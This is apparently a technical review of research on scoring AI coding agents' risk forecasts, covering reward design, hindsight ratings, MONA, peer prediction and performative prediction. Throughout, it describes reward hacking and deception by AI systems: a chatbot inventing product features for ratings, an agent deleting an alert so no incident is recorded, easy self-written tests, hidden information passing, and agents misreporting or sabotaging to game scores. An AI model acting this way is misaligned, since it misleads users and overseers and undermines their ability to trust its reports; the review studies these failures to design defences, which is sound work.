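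| The same with forecasts, but no reward for trusting and no credit for single steps | 54.2% |
| Full ANTE | 57.2% |

Most of the rise from 25.0% came from imitating successful attempts, which has little to do with forecasting. The fair comparison is with the matched baseline, which learned from the same recorded attempts and pool of tasks. It solved 51.0%, and ANTE solved 6.2 percentage points more. Learning to forecast accounts for about half of that 6.2-point gain, and the trust rewards and step credit account for the rest.

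The researchers tested full ANTE and the matched baseline three times each, with standard errors of 1.1 and 0.6 points, so luck in testing can't explain the gap. They give no standard error for the 54.2%, so the split of the gain is less certain. Luck in training might explain some of the gap, because each set of three runs tested a single trained model. But models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also gained, by 2.8 and 4.4 points.

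The gap between ANTE and its baseline is more informative than the 57.2% score. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after an audit found faulty tests in many of the problems it examined and evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. These flaws should affect ANTE and its baseline about equally, since both start from the same model and face the same problems.

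ANTE shortens the delay to seconds, but only for consequences that a project's own tests can reveal. The change that dropped the column passed all of those tests.

### Predicting which other programs will break

Su and colleagues built the Software World Model to predict the failures that a project's own tests miss. Given a proposed change, it predicts the "blast set", meaning all the components the change will break, including other services and libraries.

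They trained it on computer-generated software systems, each with four to seven services that share data and call one another. At a given point, a program proposes several changes, including a preferred one, a plausible alternative, a risky one and one that is subtly wrong. The test system runs each one from the same restored state and records what breaks.

An agent might compare dropping the Name column at once with telling the application to ignore it first. If dropping it breaks two services and ignoring it breaks none in otherwise identical test runs, the difference must come from the change. If a team instead dropped one column in March and ignored another in May, any difference in outcome could also come from the tables, the reviewers or the workload.

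The usual alternative to a trained model is to follow the dependency graph, a map of which components use which others. This method predicts that a change will break every component that depends on the changed part, directly or through other components. It raises false alarms about components that can tolerate the change, and it misses dependencies that aren't on the map. To imitate the gaps in real maps, Su and colleagues left out some dependencies, including 60% of the links that show which services read which database columns. About 35% of the broken components were reachable only through a missing link.

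They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of breakages found:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed breakages)

Suppose a change breaks three services and the model predicts four, two of them correctly. Its F1 is 4/(4 + 2 + 1), or about 0.571. The model's average F1 was also about 0.571 over 90 changes to systems it hadn't seen in training, compared with 0.431 for following the graph. But a simple logistic regression, trained on features such as the type of change and the distance between components, scored higher than either. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the outcomes of executed changes, whatever the type of model.

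The graph did better than the model when the map showed the dependency, but worse when the dependency was missing from the map. On the generated systems, the model scored 0.304 for failures involving missing links, and the graph scored 0.189.

Results on real software were weaker. Su and colleagues tested 984 changes to open-source libraries, using the test suites of packages that depend on them. In 137 cases, something broke that the graph had missed. The model's F1 on these was 0.198, against 0.137 for the graph. A model would score about 0.2 if it found one of four broken packages and raised five false alarms. Telling the model how each package used the changed function had raised its score from 0.142 to 0.198, so missing information had caused some of its errors. The score also varied by about 0.04 between training runs.

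The researchers then used a small trained model as the agent itself and let it update packages at risk before making the change. On real libraries, it identified 50% of the affected packages, up from 28% before training, but breakages fell only from 0.39 to 0.31 per task. Its overall score, which loses 0.25 for each breakage and 0.05 for each precaution, rose from 0.453 to 0.613. We can infer from these penalties that about 0.14 of the 0.16 gain came from taking fewer precautions (roughly five per task instead of eight) and only 0.02 from preventing breakages.

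### When to take a precaution and when to check first

To decide which components are worth protecting, a team needs to know how likely each one is to break, not just which ones might. Su and colleagues run their model up to 64 times on the same change and count how often each component appears in the predicted blast set. If the finance export appears in 16 of 64 predictions, its estimated risk is 25%.

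Suppose updating the export before the merge takes 1 unit of work and repairing it after a failure takes 20. Without the update, the expected repair work is 20 times the probability of failure, so the team should update the export first if that probability is above 1/20, or 5%.

A third option is to test the export against the change for 0.2 and update it only if the test fails. At a risk of 10%, the expected costs are:

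| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 × 20 = 2 |
| Update the export at once | 1 |
| Check first, then update it if necessary | 0.2 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.3 |

At these prices, checking first is best when the risk is between about 1% and 80%. The team should leave the export alone if the risk is lower and update it without checking if the risk is higher.

The rule assumes that a check always finds the problem. If it finds only half of the failures, checking first at 10% risk costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.25, which is more than updating the export at once. At this risk, checking first is worthwhile only if the check catches at least 63% of failures. The rule also assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated. If failures happen 10% of the time when the model predicts 0.5%, the team will leave alone components that it should have checked.

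Predictions can be unnecessary when checking takes little effort. In Su and colleagues' planning experiments, precautions based on the model's probabilities averaged a score of 0.757, and following the graph averaged 0.685. Checking every component averaged 0.780 when the penalty per check was 0.02, and 0.826 when it was 0.01. Prediction is most useful when there are too many components to check or each check takes a lot of effort.

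Training a machine-learning model is one such check that takes a lot of computation. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace many of these runs with predictions. They trained a small language model on nearly 500,000 records of programs and their output, then tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks. Its predicted output matched the real output in 77.9% of cases, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without this training. Their agent actually runs a program mainly when the model's confidence is low. It also runs any program whose predicted score is the best so far, because a wrong prediction there could affect the final answer.

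### What a test copy leaves out

A test copy usually has fewer users and less data than the real service, so some failures never appear in it. For example, removing a column in some databases briefly requires exclusive access to the table. The command gets this access immediately in an idle copy, but in a busy service it may have to wait for a long report to finish, and every new request then queues behind it. The failure in GitLab's guide, where running processes keep an outdated table layout in memory, appears in the copy only if the team keeps the old version running there and sends it requests.

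Slow damage to data is even harder to catch. Suppose the script that filled the two newer name columns split each name at the last space, so that "Gabriel García Márquez" got the last name "Márquez" instead of "García Márquez". Nothing crashes, and a test that only checks whether both columns contain text will pass. The wrong names spread to invoices and mailing lists. By the time a customer complains, the team has dropped the column with the full names. Running the copy for several weeks might expose the error, but the team would again have to wait for the result.

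Unrecorded dependencies are a more serious problem because they affect the grading too. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the hidden dependencies were missing from the map but present in the system that ran the changes, so the runs could reveal the failures. In a company, an unrecorded program will probably be missing from the test copy too. If the copy lacks the finance export, dropping the column breaks nothing in it, and the training rewards the agent for confidently forecasting no harm.

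Even a test system that exposes most failures can make an agent overconfident. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are harmful and the test system exposes 30 of them. The other 970 changes pass, but 20 of them, or about 2%, are harmful. An agent that had learned to predict the test results perfectly would put the risk of harm from each of those 970 changes close to zero.

A team can estimate the gap between a test system and production by taking past changes that caused incidents, running them in the test system, and counting how many fail there. The changes that pass show what the test system is missing. But this method covers only failures that someone noticed and traced to a change, so the true gap may be larger.

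## What can be scored while the outcome is still unknown?

After a change passes in a test system, a team may still have to wait weeks for the real outcome. In the meantime, it can compare the agent's claim with the experience of the first few users, a simulated outcome, the agent's answers to related questions, or other forecasters' answers to the same question. Any of these substitutes can differ from what later happens, and an agent trained on one will learn its errors too.

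### Early results from a staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of its users, such as 1%, and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. During the first stage, it compares the error rates of the new and old versions over the same hours, so that a busy afternoon affects both.

Suppose the service handles a million requests an hour, of which 0.1% normally fail. The new version gets 10,000 requests an hour, and if the change has no effect on errors, about 10 of them should fail, give or take three. If the change doubles the error rate, about 20 will fail, so an hour is usually enough to notice. If it raises the error rate by a tenth, the company needs about 800,000 requests to detect the difference reliably, which takes more than three days at this stage.

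To score a 90-day claim from the first day's errors, the team has to know how often past changes were harmful, both when errors rose on the first day and when they didn't. Suppose 20 of its last 1,000 changes were harmful, and the first-day error rate rose for 12 of those 20 and for 29 of the 980 harmless ones. The risk of harm is then 12/41, or 29%, if the error rate rises and 8/959, or 0.8%, if it doesn't. The team can give the agent's claim a provisional grade, which is its expected Brier score if the updated risk is correct.

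An agent that stated a 5% risk would score 0.27 after a rise and 0.01 after a clean day. If the agent has no information beyond what past changes show, the updated risk averages out to the agent's own estimate, so honesty still gives the best expected score. The method goes wrong when the agent knows more. Suppose one agent has found the finance export and puts the risk of dropping the Name column at 60%, while a second has missed it and says 1%. After a clean first day, the first agent's provisional score is 0.36 and the second's is 0.008. The team has to replace both scores when the export fails on day 41.

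A day without problems is stronger evidence that a change is safe when harm usually appears quickly, and how quickly it appeared differed widely among the projects that Cabral and colleagues studied. Some changes can't be released in stages. A company can give new code to 1% of its users, but if all users share one database table, dropping a column immediately affects every program that reads it.

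A harmful change can make early metrics look better. If an agent removes a check that rejects orders with incomplete addresses, fewer requests fail on the first day, but undeliverable parcels come back two weeks later. Training that rewarded low first-day error rates would encourage more changes like this.

### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate responses as soon as they see them. A person who rates advice this way has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. For example, people can give a reassuring "safe to merge" a high rating whether or not the code is safe.

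Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a score. The system gives advice, a real or simulated user acts on it, and a language model simulates what happens next. The simulator's assumptions about the world must not depend on what the system said, so that the system can't improve its rating by making the future sound better.

The researchers tested this on chatbots that advised simulated users about products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. The user needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot about it. They measured how well the user did with a "true utility", which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase,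 it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

A larger language model played the user, the rater and the simulator. With immediate ratings, a small model learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. With simulated hindsight, the average rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, the simulations were less accurate, but true utility was still 0.12.

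The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
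| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. People rated both chatbots almost equally until they knew what they had bought. However, people rated only the finished chatbots, and the feedback used to train them came from a language model.

The outcome in these tasks was also easy to simulate, because it depended on a feature in a product table. For the column removal, a simulator that left out the finance export would be as misleading as a test copy without the export. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors give the adviser no reason to distort its advice, since the errors don't depend on the advice. But a coding agent also writes the change that the simulator evaluates, so it could learn which kinds of damage the simulator fails to detect.

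### Rewarding a step for what an overseer can foresee

Outcomes can also mislead when an agent takes several steps. Suppose an agent first deletes the alert that monitors the finance export and later drops the column. The incident tracker stays empty, so a reward for "no recorded incident" would reinforce both steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this multi-step reward hacking, where a plan that needs at least two steps to work earns a high reward in a way the agent's designers didn't want.

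Their method removes later rewards from the calculation:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards.
- MONA favours the action with the highest immediate reward plus an overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without observing its consequences. A reviewer who saw no good reason to delete the alert would give that step a low score, and a clean record later couldn't raise that score. The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

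In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming task and earned a reward if they were correct. It then wrote the program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

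MONA depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a loan-review task, ordinary training taught the model to disguise forbidden information and pass it from its first step to its second, and MONA prevented this. When the researchers instead had a frozen model finish the task and based the approval on its result, the behavior returned. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a danger of hindsight feedback like that in RLHS.

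RLHS and MONA address different failures. RLHS targets single answers that sound better than they are, such as a false assurance about a product. MONA can't prevent these, because an agent can still mislead the overseer into approving a single step. MONA targets sequences in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later, which the simulated outcomes in RLHS can reward.

MONA is also limited by what the overseer can foresee, so a reviewer who has never heard of the finance export will approve the drop. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the effect of a less knowledgeable overseer. The task is a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can score twice if it first blocks a camera with a box. In the original MONA data, agents with ordinary training cheated this way in 91.5% of attempts. Under MONA with an ideal overseer, they never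 cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training.

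### Checking forecasts against each other

A team can identify some bad forecasts before the outcome is known, because probabilities for related events must be consistent. Suppose an agent gives a 4% risk that a merge will cause an incident within 7 days and a 3% risk within 30 days. Any incident in the first 7 days also falls within the 30, so at least one number is wrong. Someone could exploit this by selling the agent a 4-cent ticket that pays $1 if an incident occurs within 7 days, and buying from it a 3-cent ticket that pays $1 if one occurs within 30 days. They would gain a cent whatever happens, plus a dollar if the first incident comes between day 8 and day 30.

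A more demanding check uses conditional probabilities. If the agent gives a 10% chance that another program still reads the Name column, and a 50% chance of an incident if one does, it should give a 5% chance that both happen.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten such rules on forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. It measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee, then compared it with each forecaster's Brier score on questions that had since resolved. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency and the Brier score rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

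| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, as in the 10% and 50% example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| One event implies another, as with 7 and 30 days | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check correlated well with Brier scores on both sets of questions, but part of that correlation exists because stronger models are better in general. Error rates on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, slightly higher than the check that corresponds to the 7-day and 30-day rule. For merge claims, that rule is therefore useful for catching careless answers but is weak evidence of which agent forecasts better. The sample of forecasters was also small.

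Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to make them consistent. This improved consistency on the rules the program used, but didn't reliably improve it on other rules or make the forecasts more accurate. The researchers left training a model for consistency to future work, and warned that it could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. For example, an agent that put every risk at 0% would pass both of the merge checks above.

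### Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

Forecasts can also be scored against the judgement of other forecasters. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 such schemes. One is reciprocal scoring, in which two groups answer the same questions and each group earns more the closer its median forecast comes to the other's. If forecasters expect the other group's median to be close to the truth, their best strategy is to work out the truth themselves.

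In the main experiment that Lehmann describes, 1,284 people made forecasts for a flat fee, for a proper score based on the outcome, or for a score based on how well they predicted the forecasts of a team with an outstanding record. People scored on predicting the team made significantly more accurate forecasts than people who got the flat fee. They were slightly less accurate than people scored on outcomes, but that difference wasn't significant. However, the team's own rewards depended on outcomes, so the experiment didn't show what happens when two ordinary groups score each other.

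Rewarding agreement can discourage people from using what only they know. If only one agent has found the finance export, it might expect the others to say 2% and score best by saying 2% too. Participants can also coordinate. In another experiment in the review, people who played repeatedly soon settled on false answers that paid more, and they were less truthful than people paid a flat fee. Lehmann calls the evidence for these schemes "sparse and weak" and advises against using them in practice yet.

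Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to solve the problem of private knowledge by having forecasters answer in sequence. Each one sees all the earlier forecasts, and after each forecast the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who changed the estimate from p₀ to p receives:

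r ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

Suppose an agent finds the export and raises the estimate from 2% to 60%. If later forecasters take the finding seriously and the market ends at 50%, the agent earns 1.25. If they ignore it and the market ends at 2%, the agent loses 0.81.

The scheme rewards honesty because the last forecaster has seen the agent's forecast and the evidence from everyone who came later. If that forecaster believes the agent and reasons correctly, the agent's best guess of the final forecast is its own honest estimate. An agent could try to shift the final forecast by exaggerating, but evidence from later forecasters dilutes its influence. The last few forecasters have too few others after them for this dilution to work, so they receive a flat fee.

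Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters start with the same beliefs and update them rationally, that each has some information, and that their evidence is independent given the outcome. If each forecaster privately receives a warning in 70% of harmful cases and 30% of harmless ones, the paper's bound implies that 45 later forecasters are enough to limit the effect of an exaggeration on the final forecast to at most one percentage point on average. The researchers call for experiments to test the scheme.

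The independence assumption is doubtful for copies of one model. Suppose each of 20 copies has an 80% chance of overlooking the finance export. If they make this mistake independently, the chance that all 20 overlook it is about 1%. If a shared habit causes the mistake, the chance is 80%, and when it happens the forecasts will agree closely on a risk that is far too low. Using different models may not be enough, since GPT and Gemini were both overconfident when they judged each other's patches in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. Giving each copy different evidence, such as query logs for one and the finance team's scripts for another, would help more than adding copies that all read the same diff.

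Lehmann recommends scoring against the truth wherever it is available, because honest reporting then earns the best expected score regardless of what others report. A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if each claim has only a fixed chance of being scored, so the truth doesn't have to be available for every claim. A team that can trace the consequences of only one merge in ten could therefore pick that tenth at random and score the claims about those merges against what happened.

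## What goes wrong when the claim decides whether the change goes ahead?

Scoring a random tenth of the merges keeps an agent honest only if its claims don't affect which changes the team merges. If the agent reports a 60% risk of failure, the team will probably block the change, and then nobody learns whether it would have failed. The agent's forecasts therefore partly determine which of them can be scored.

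### Blocked changes have no outcome

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders can find out whether an applicant would repay a loan only by granting it. Similarly, Meta doesn't see what the diffs that RADAR stops would have done.

The labels that do arrive can also mislead. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 changes a 20% risk of harm. Reviewers who know the code well merge the 40 that look harmless to them, and two of those fail. The other 60 would have caused 18 failures. The agent's 20% was right across all 100 changes, but the recorded failure rate is 5%, so its forecasts look four times too high. Training on this record would teach the agent to say 5%. If the reviewers then trusted that number and merged all 100 changes, 20 would fail. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't reveal the mistake.

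### How a merge threshold rewards false numbers

Suppose a team merges a change if the agent puts the risk at 5% or less, and gives blocked changes a score of 0. The agent's best report then depends on how the team turns the Brier score into a reward:

| Reward for a merged change | What the agent believes | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the Brier score | 10% risk | Says 10%, blocked, earns 0 | Says 5%, merged, earns 0.91 on average |
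| Minus the Brier score | 4% risk | Says 4%, merged, loses 0.04 on average | Says 6%, blocked, earns 0 |

With the first reward, any merge is better for the agent than none. Even an agent certain that the change will fail earns about 0.10 by forecasting a 5% chance of failure. With the second, the agent does best by getting every change blocked unless it is certain of the result. The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that every forecast gets scored.

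*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) studies the same problem in lending. A lender asks people how likely a neighbour is to repay, and lends only if the answer is above a threshold. If people are paid nothing when the loan is refused, someone who thinks the probability of repayment is below the threshold can still gain by reporting one just above it.

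One fix is to give the agent a fixed reward when the change is blocked, equal to what an honest forecaster would expect to earn if its risk estimate were exactly at the threshold. For the merge rule with the first reward, this is 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9525. An agent that believes the risk is 10% now does better by saying so, because it earns 0.9525 instead of the 0.9075 it would expect from saying 5%. An agent that believes the risk is 4% also does better by saying so, because it expects 0.9616 instead of the 0.9525 it would get if the change were blocked.

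The team can get the same result by paying nothing for blocked changes and 0.0475 minus the Brier score for merged ones. The payment for a merged change then averages zero at the threshold. York and colleagues show that the fixed payment fails with a quadratic score if the lender accepts repayment probabilities below 50%. They therefore use a different scoring rule, which can be set to average zero at any threshold, and prove that it is proper for a single forecaster.

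This repair gives the agent a reason to be honest about whether the change should merge, but it doesn't supply the missing labels. An agent that believes the risk is 10% gets the same score whether it says 10% or 90%, because the change is blocked either way. For loan approvals, York and colleagues prove that forecasters again have an incentive to give an exact number when several people forecast at once, provided the others might get the loan approved regardless of what any one forecaster says.

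Their rule can fail when the lender has money for only one loan. In their example, a forecaster earns 0.07 on average by being honest, but 0.17 by claiming that one borrower will certainly default so that the other gets the loan. An agent could mislead a team in the same way if the team had time to merge only one of two changes before a code freeze. When loans are limited, the researchers propose a different payment scheme based on auction theory.

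### Approving some changes at random

To learn what blocked changes would have done, a team has to merge some of them. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, analyse a decision maker who asks experts what would happen under each option. They prove that a scoring rule can give experts in a market a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen, because an expert loses nothing by lying about an option that has no chance.

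The score must also be divided by the probability that the chosen option had of being selected. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and rarely graded questions count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

Suppose the team merges every change rated at 5% or less and holds a lottery for the rest, in which each change has a 2% chance of being merged. A merged change from the lottery counts 50 times. An agent that believes the risk is 10% can expect:

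- **Saying 10%:** 0.02 × 50 × 0.91 = 0.9100
- **Saying 5%:** 1 × 0.9075 = 0.9075

Honesty is better by 0.0025, the squared distance between 5% and 10%, just as it would be if the forecast decided nothing.

The lottery also corrects the team's record of how often high-risk changes cause harm. If the team merges 20 of 1,000 high-risk changes by lottery and four fail, it can estimate that 20% of the 1,000 are harmful, give or take nine percentage points. But the team has caused four failures that it could have avoided, and the lottery has to include changes that might delete customers' data.

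A smaller chance of merging causes fewer failures but requires larger weights. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of any option approaches zero. In training, the large weights add noise. With the 2% lottery, the honest agent's score typically varies by about 6.6 around its average of 0.91, while its advantage over the dishonest agent is 0.0025. The agent would need about seven million such claims just to reduce the random error in its average score to the size of that advantage. Rewarding merged changes with minus the Brier score lowers the number to about half a million, which is still far too many.

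Hudson (2024, *Joint Scoring Rules*) adds that people often can't commit to taking a very bad option at random, or don't know exactly how likely they are to take it. A team could limit the lottery to changes whose failure it can undo, but forecasts about the most dangerous changes would still go unscored.

Another approach is to ask only for a recommendation. The agent could score 1 point if a merged change proves harmless, lose 19 if it proves harmful, and score 0 if it advises against merging. It then expects to gain from recommending a merge only if it thinks the risk of harm is below 5%, just as ANTE's penalty for a wrong forecast sets a target accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved in 2014 that a decision maker who wants the highest expected value can always get honest recommendations without a lottery. The team has to decide in advance how bad a failure would be, and it learns only whether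 the agent thinks the risk is above or below 5%.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how to get a probability too. The team adds a proper score for the option it chooses, scaled so that the score can never outweigh the difference in value between the options. The team must know a minimum for that difference, so the method doesn't work for changes close to the threshold.

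### When the forecast changes the risk

A forecast can also affect a change after the team merges it. An engineer who reads "safe to merge" might not watch the logs, and a small error could then grow into an incident. A warning might lead the team to prepare a backup, which lowers the risk. It might also lead developers to revert the change at the first odd message, which makes a forecast of a revert come true. Predictions that change the chance of the event they predict are called performative.

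Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models two kinds of influence. In the first, called drift, the risk moves towards the forecast:

new risk = α × stated risk + (1 − α) × original risk

If α is 0.02, the risk moves by 0.02 percentage points for every point by which the forecast is off. Chan's formula for the quadratic score gives these results:

| Original risk | Report with the best expected Brier score | Risk after that report |
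|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.98% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.98% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 9.98% |

The forecast barely changes the risk, but the agent still gets its best expected score by reporting a 2% risk as 1%. Forecasts of rarer events get better Brier scores on average, and a small understatement worsens the expected score only by the square of the error. For the same reason, the agent does best to exaggerate if warnings make people more careful. If that effect is as strong as the one above, its best report for a 2% risk is about 2.9%.

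In Chan's second model, reversion, a confident forecast makes the outcome less predictable, as might happen when a team relaxes after hearing "safe". Here too, the agent does best by overstating risks below 50%. Chan proves that in both models, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the original probability is the best report only if it is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Honesty is harder to define when the forecast changes the risk. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. More than one forecast can meet this definition. In their example, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published.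 The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast that makes a run unlikely.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. If the influence varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly at 0% or 100%. They also prove that for a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast's error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. At a strength of 0.02 and a forecast of 1%, the limit is about one percentage point, and the middle row of the table reaches it. At a strength of 0.1, the error could be almost five points, as large as the whole merge threshold.

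### Audits, modified rules and fixed outcomes

Chan adds audits that penalize the forecaster more the further its report is from the true probability. If the expected penalty is five times the squared distance, the best report for a 2% risk under drift rises from 1.0% to 1.84%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 2% but never all the way, because the forecaster faces almost no penalty for a tiny lie and still gains a little from the lie's influence. If the forecaster instead gets a flat reward minus the audit penalty, honesty is best. But the auditor has to know something about the true probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

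Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions, specially designed scoring rules can make the error as small as the designer likes, if the strength of the influence has a known limit. These rules have to penalize errors at some probabilities far more heavily than at others, so a model trained with them might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, such as "harmless", "reverted" and "caused an incident", no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

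Another way to avoid the incentive is to train on recorded outcomes. When an agent makes a new forecast for an old merge, the forecast can't change what happened, so an ordinary proper score rewards matching the record. A team could use the new forecasts for a while, record the outcomes and train again. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeating this process converges on an honest forecast. If there are several honest forecasts, the starting point determines which one the training reaches. Hudson warns that a model trained only on past outcomes might still learn to use its influence once it can affect new ones.

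### Conditional and competing forecasts

A team can also ask the agent what would happen under each possible response. For example, it can ask for the risk if an engineer watches the logs for a day and the risk if nobody does, instead of asking for a single overall risk. Boeken and colleagues prove that the correct answers then don't depend on what the agent says, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the team's choice of response. That condition isn't met if, for example, the forecast also makes the engineer on watch less attentive.

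The team still sees the result of only one response, so the agent can improve its score by steering the choice. Boeken and colleagues give an example with two options, one with a 50% chance of success and one with 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks the better option and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the other one and the expected score improves to about 0.19. This halves the chance of success, and the false 20% forecast can't be checked because the better option is never tried.

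The forecaster gains because the 25% option is easier to predict. The expected Brier score, as shown earlier, is the forecast's squared error plus a part that depends only on the true probability, and that second part is lower for outcomes that are nearly certain. Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating the first part alone from repeated cases. Suppose the agent states a 5% risk for 500 similar merges and 40 of them, or 8%, fail. The estimate is:

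(0.08 − 0.05)² − 0.08 × 0.92/499 ≈ 0.00075

The subtraction removes the error that chance would cause even if the forecasts were perfect. The method needs at least two cases with the same true risk for every option the team might choose, but a team drops the Name column only once.

Hudson instead has forecasters compete. Each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of its rivals for the same outcome. If a forecaster steers the team to an option that is easier to predict, its rivals' scores improve too, so it gains no advantage. In the merge example, an agent that believes the risk is 10% but says 5% gets the change merged, but on average it scores 0.0025 worse than an honest rival.

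Hudson proves that with at least two forecasters and a suitable decision rule, in equilibrium the decision maker always chooses the best option and receives honest forecasts about it. One such rule is to act on the most favourable forecast for each option. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them has missed the finance export and forecasts 1%, a team using this rule would drop the column despite the other's warning.

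Hudson also tested the idea with small neural networks in a simulated world with eight options and eight outcomes. Without competition, forecasts across all the options improved at first but then became less accurate, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kept improving. Competition also removed much of the manipulation that a model had already learned.

### When the agent also writes the change

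A coding agent has more control than these forecasters because it can choose what to forecast. Suppose its reward for each merged change is 0.0475 minus the Brier score. If it forecasts honestly, it receives about 0.009 on average for a necessary database change with a 4% risk, and about 0.047 for a comment edit with a 0.1% risk. The agent could therefore favour trivial edits, or split one edit into ten pull requests and collect the reward ten times.

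An agent could even raise its score by deliberately breaking things. Under the 2% lottery, an agent that ruins a change and reports a 100% risk scores 1 on average, more than the 0.96 for an honest forecast about the database change. Chen and colleagues mention 2009 research by Shi and colleagues on forecasters who can affect the event, which uses scoring rules designed to reward only helpful actions.

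The repairs differ in whether they remove these incentives:

| Repair | Does trivial work still pay more? | Does altering the record still pay? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that averages zero at the threshold | Yes | Yes | Proof |
| Random approval with weighted scores | Yes | Yes | Proof |
| Reward equal to the result's value to the team | No, if the team values the work correctly | Yes | Proof |
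| Flat reward minus audit cost | No | No, if the auditor doesn't rely on the record | Proof |
| Estimated forecast error only | No | Yes | Proof and synthetic data |
| Competing forecasters | No, if rivals know as much as the agent | Yes | Proof and small neural networks |
| Training on past outcomes | No, the changes are already chosen | No, if the agent can't edit old records | Proof in simple models |

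The proofs concern whether forecasts are honest, and the entries in the two middle columns follow from how each reward works. None of these papers tested its repair on a language model. The experiments described earlier did train language models on past events, but the models' forecasts had no effect on the outcomes.

Competition between forecasters works less well when one of them wrote the code. That agent could hide a flaw that its rival is unlikely to find, forecast the failure and win. It would have no such motive if a separate model made the forecasts and the agent got no reward for their accuracy. But those forecasts would then lack whatever the agent knows about its own work.

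Altering the record is harder to prevent through scoring. Chen and colleagues note in their paper on decision markets that strictly proper scoring rules require whoever runs the market to observe the outcome correctly. In the earlier example, the agent that deleted the alert on the finance export could also confidently forecast "no recorded incident" and be right. Ordinary access controls can stop an agent from editing alerts or the incident tracker.
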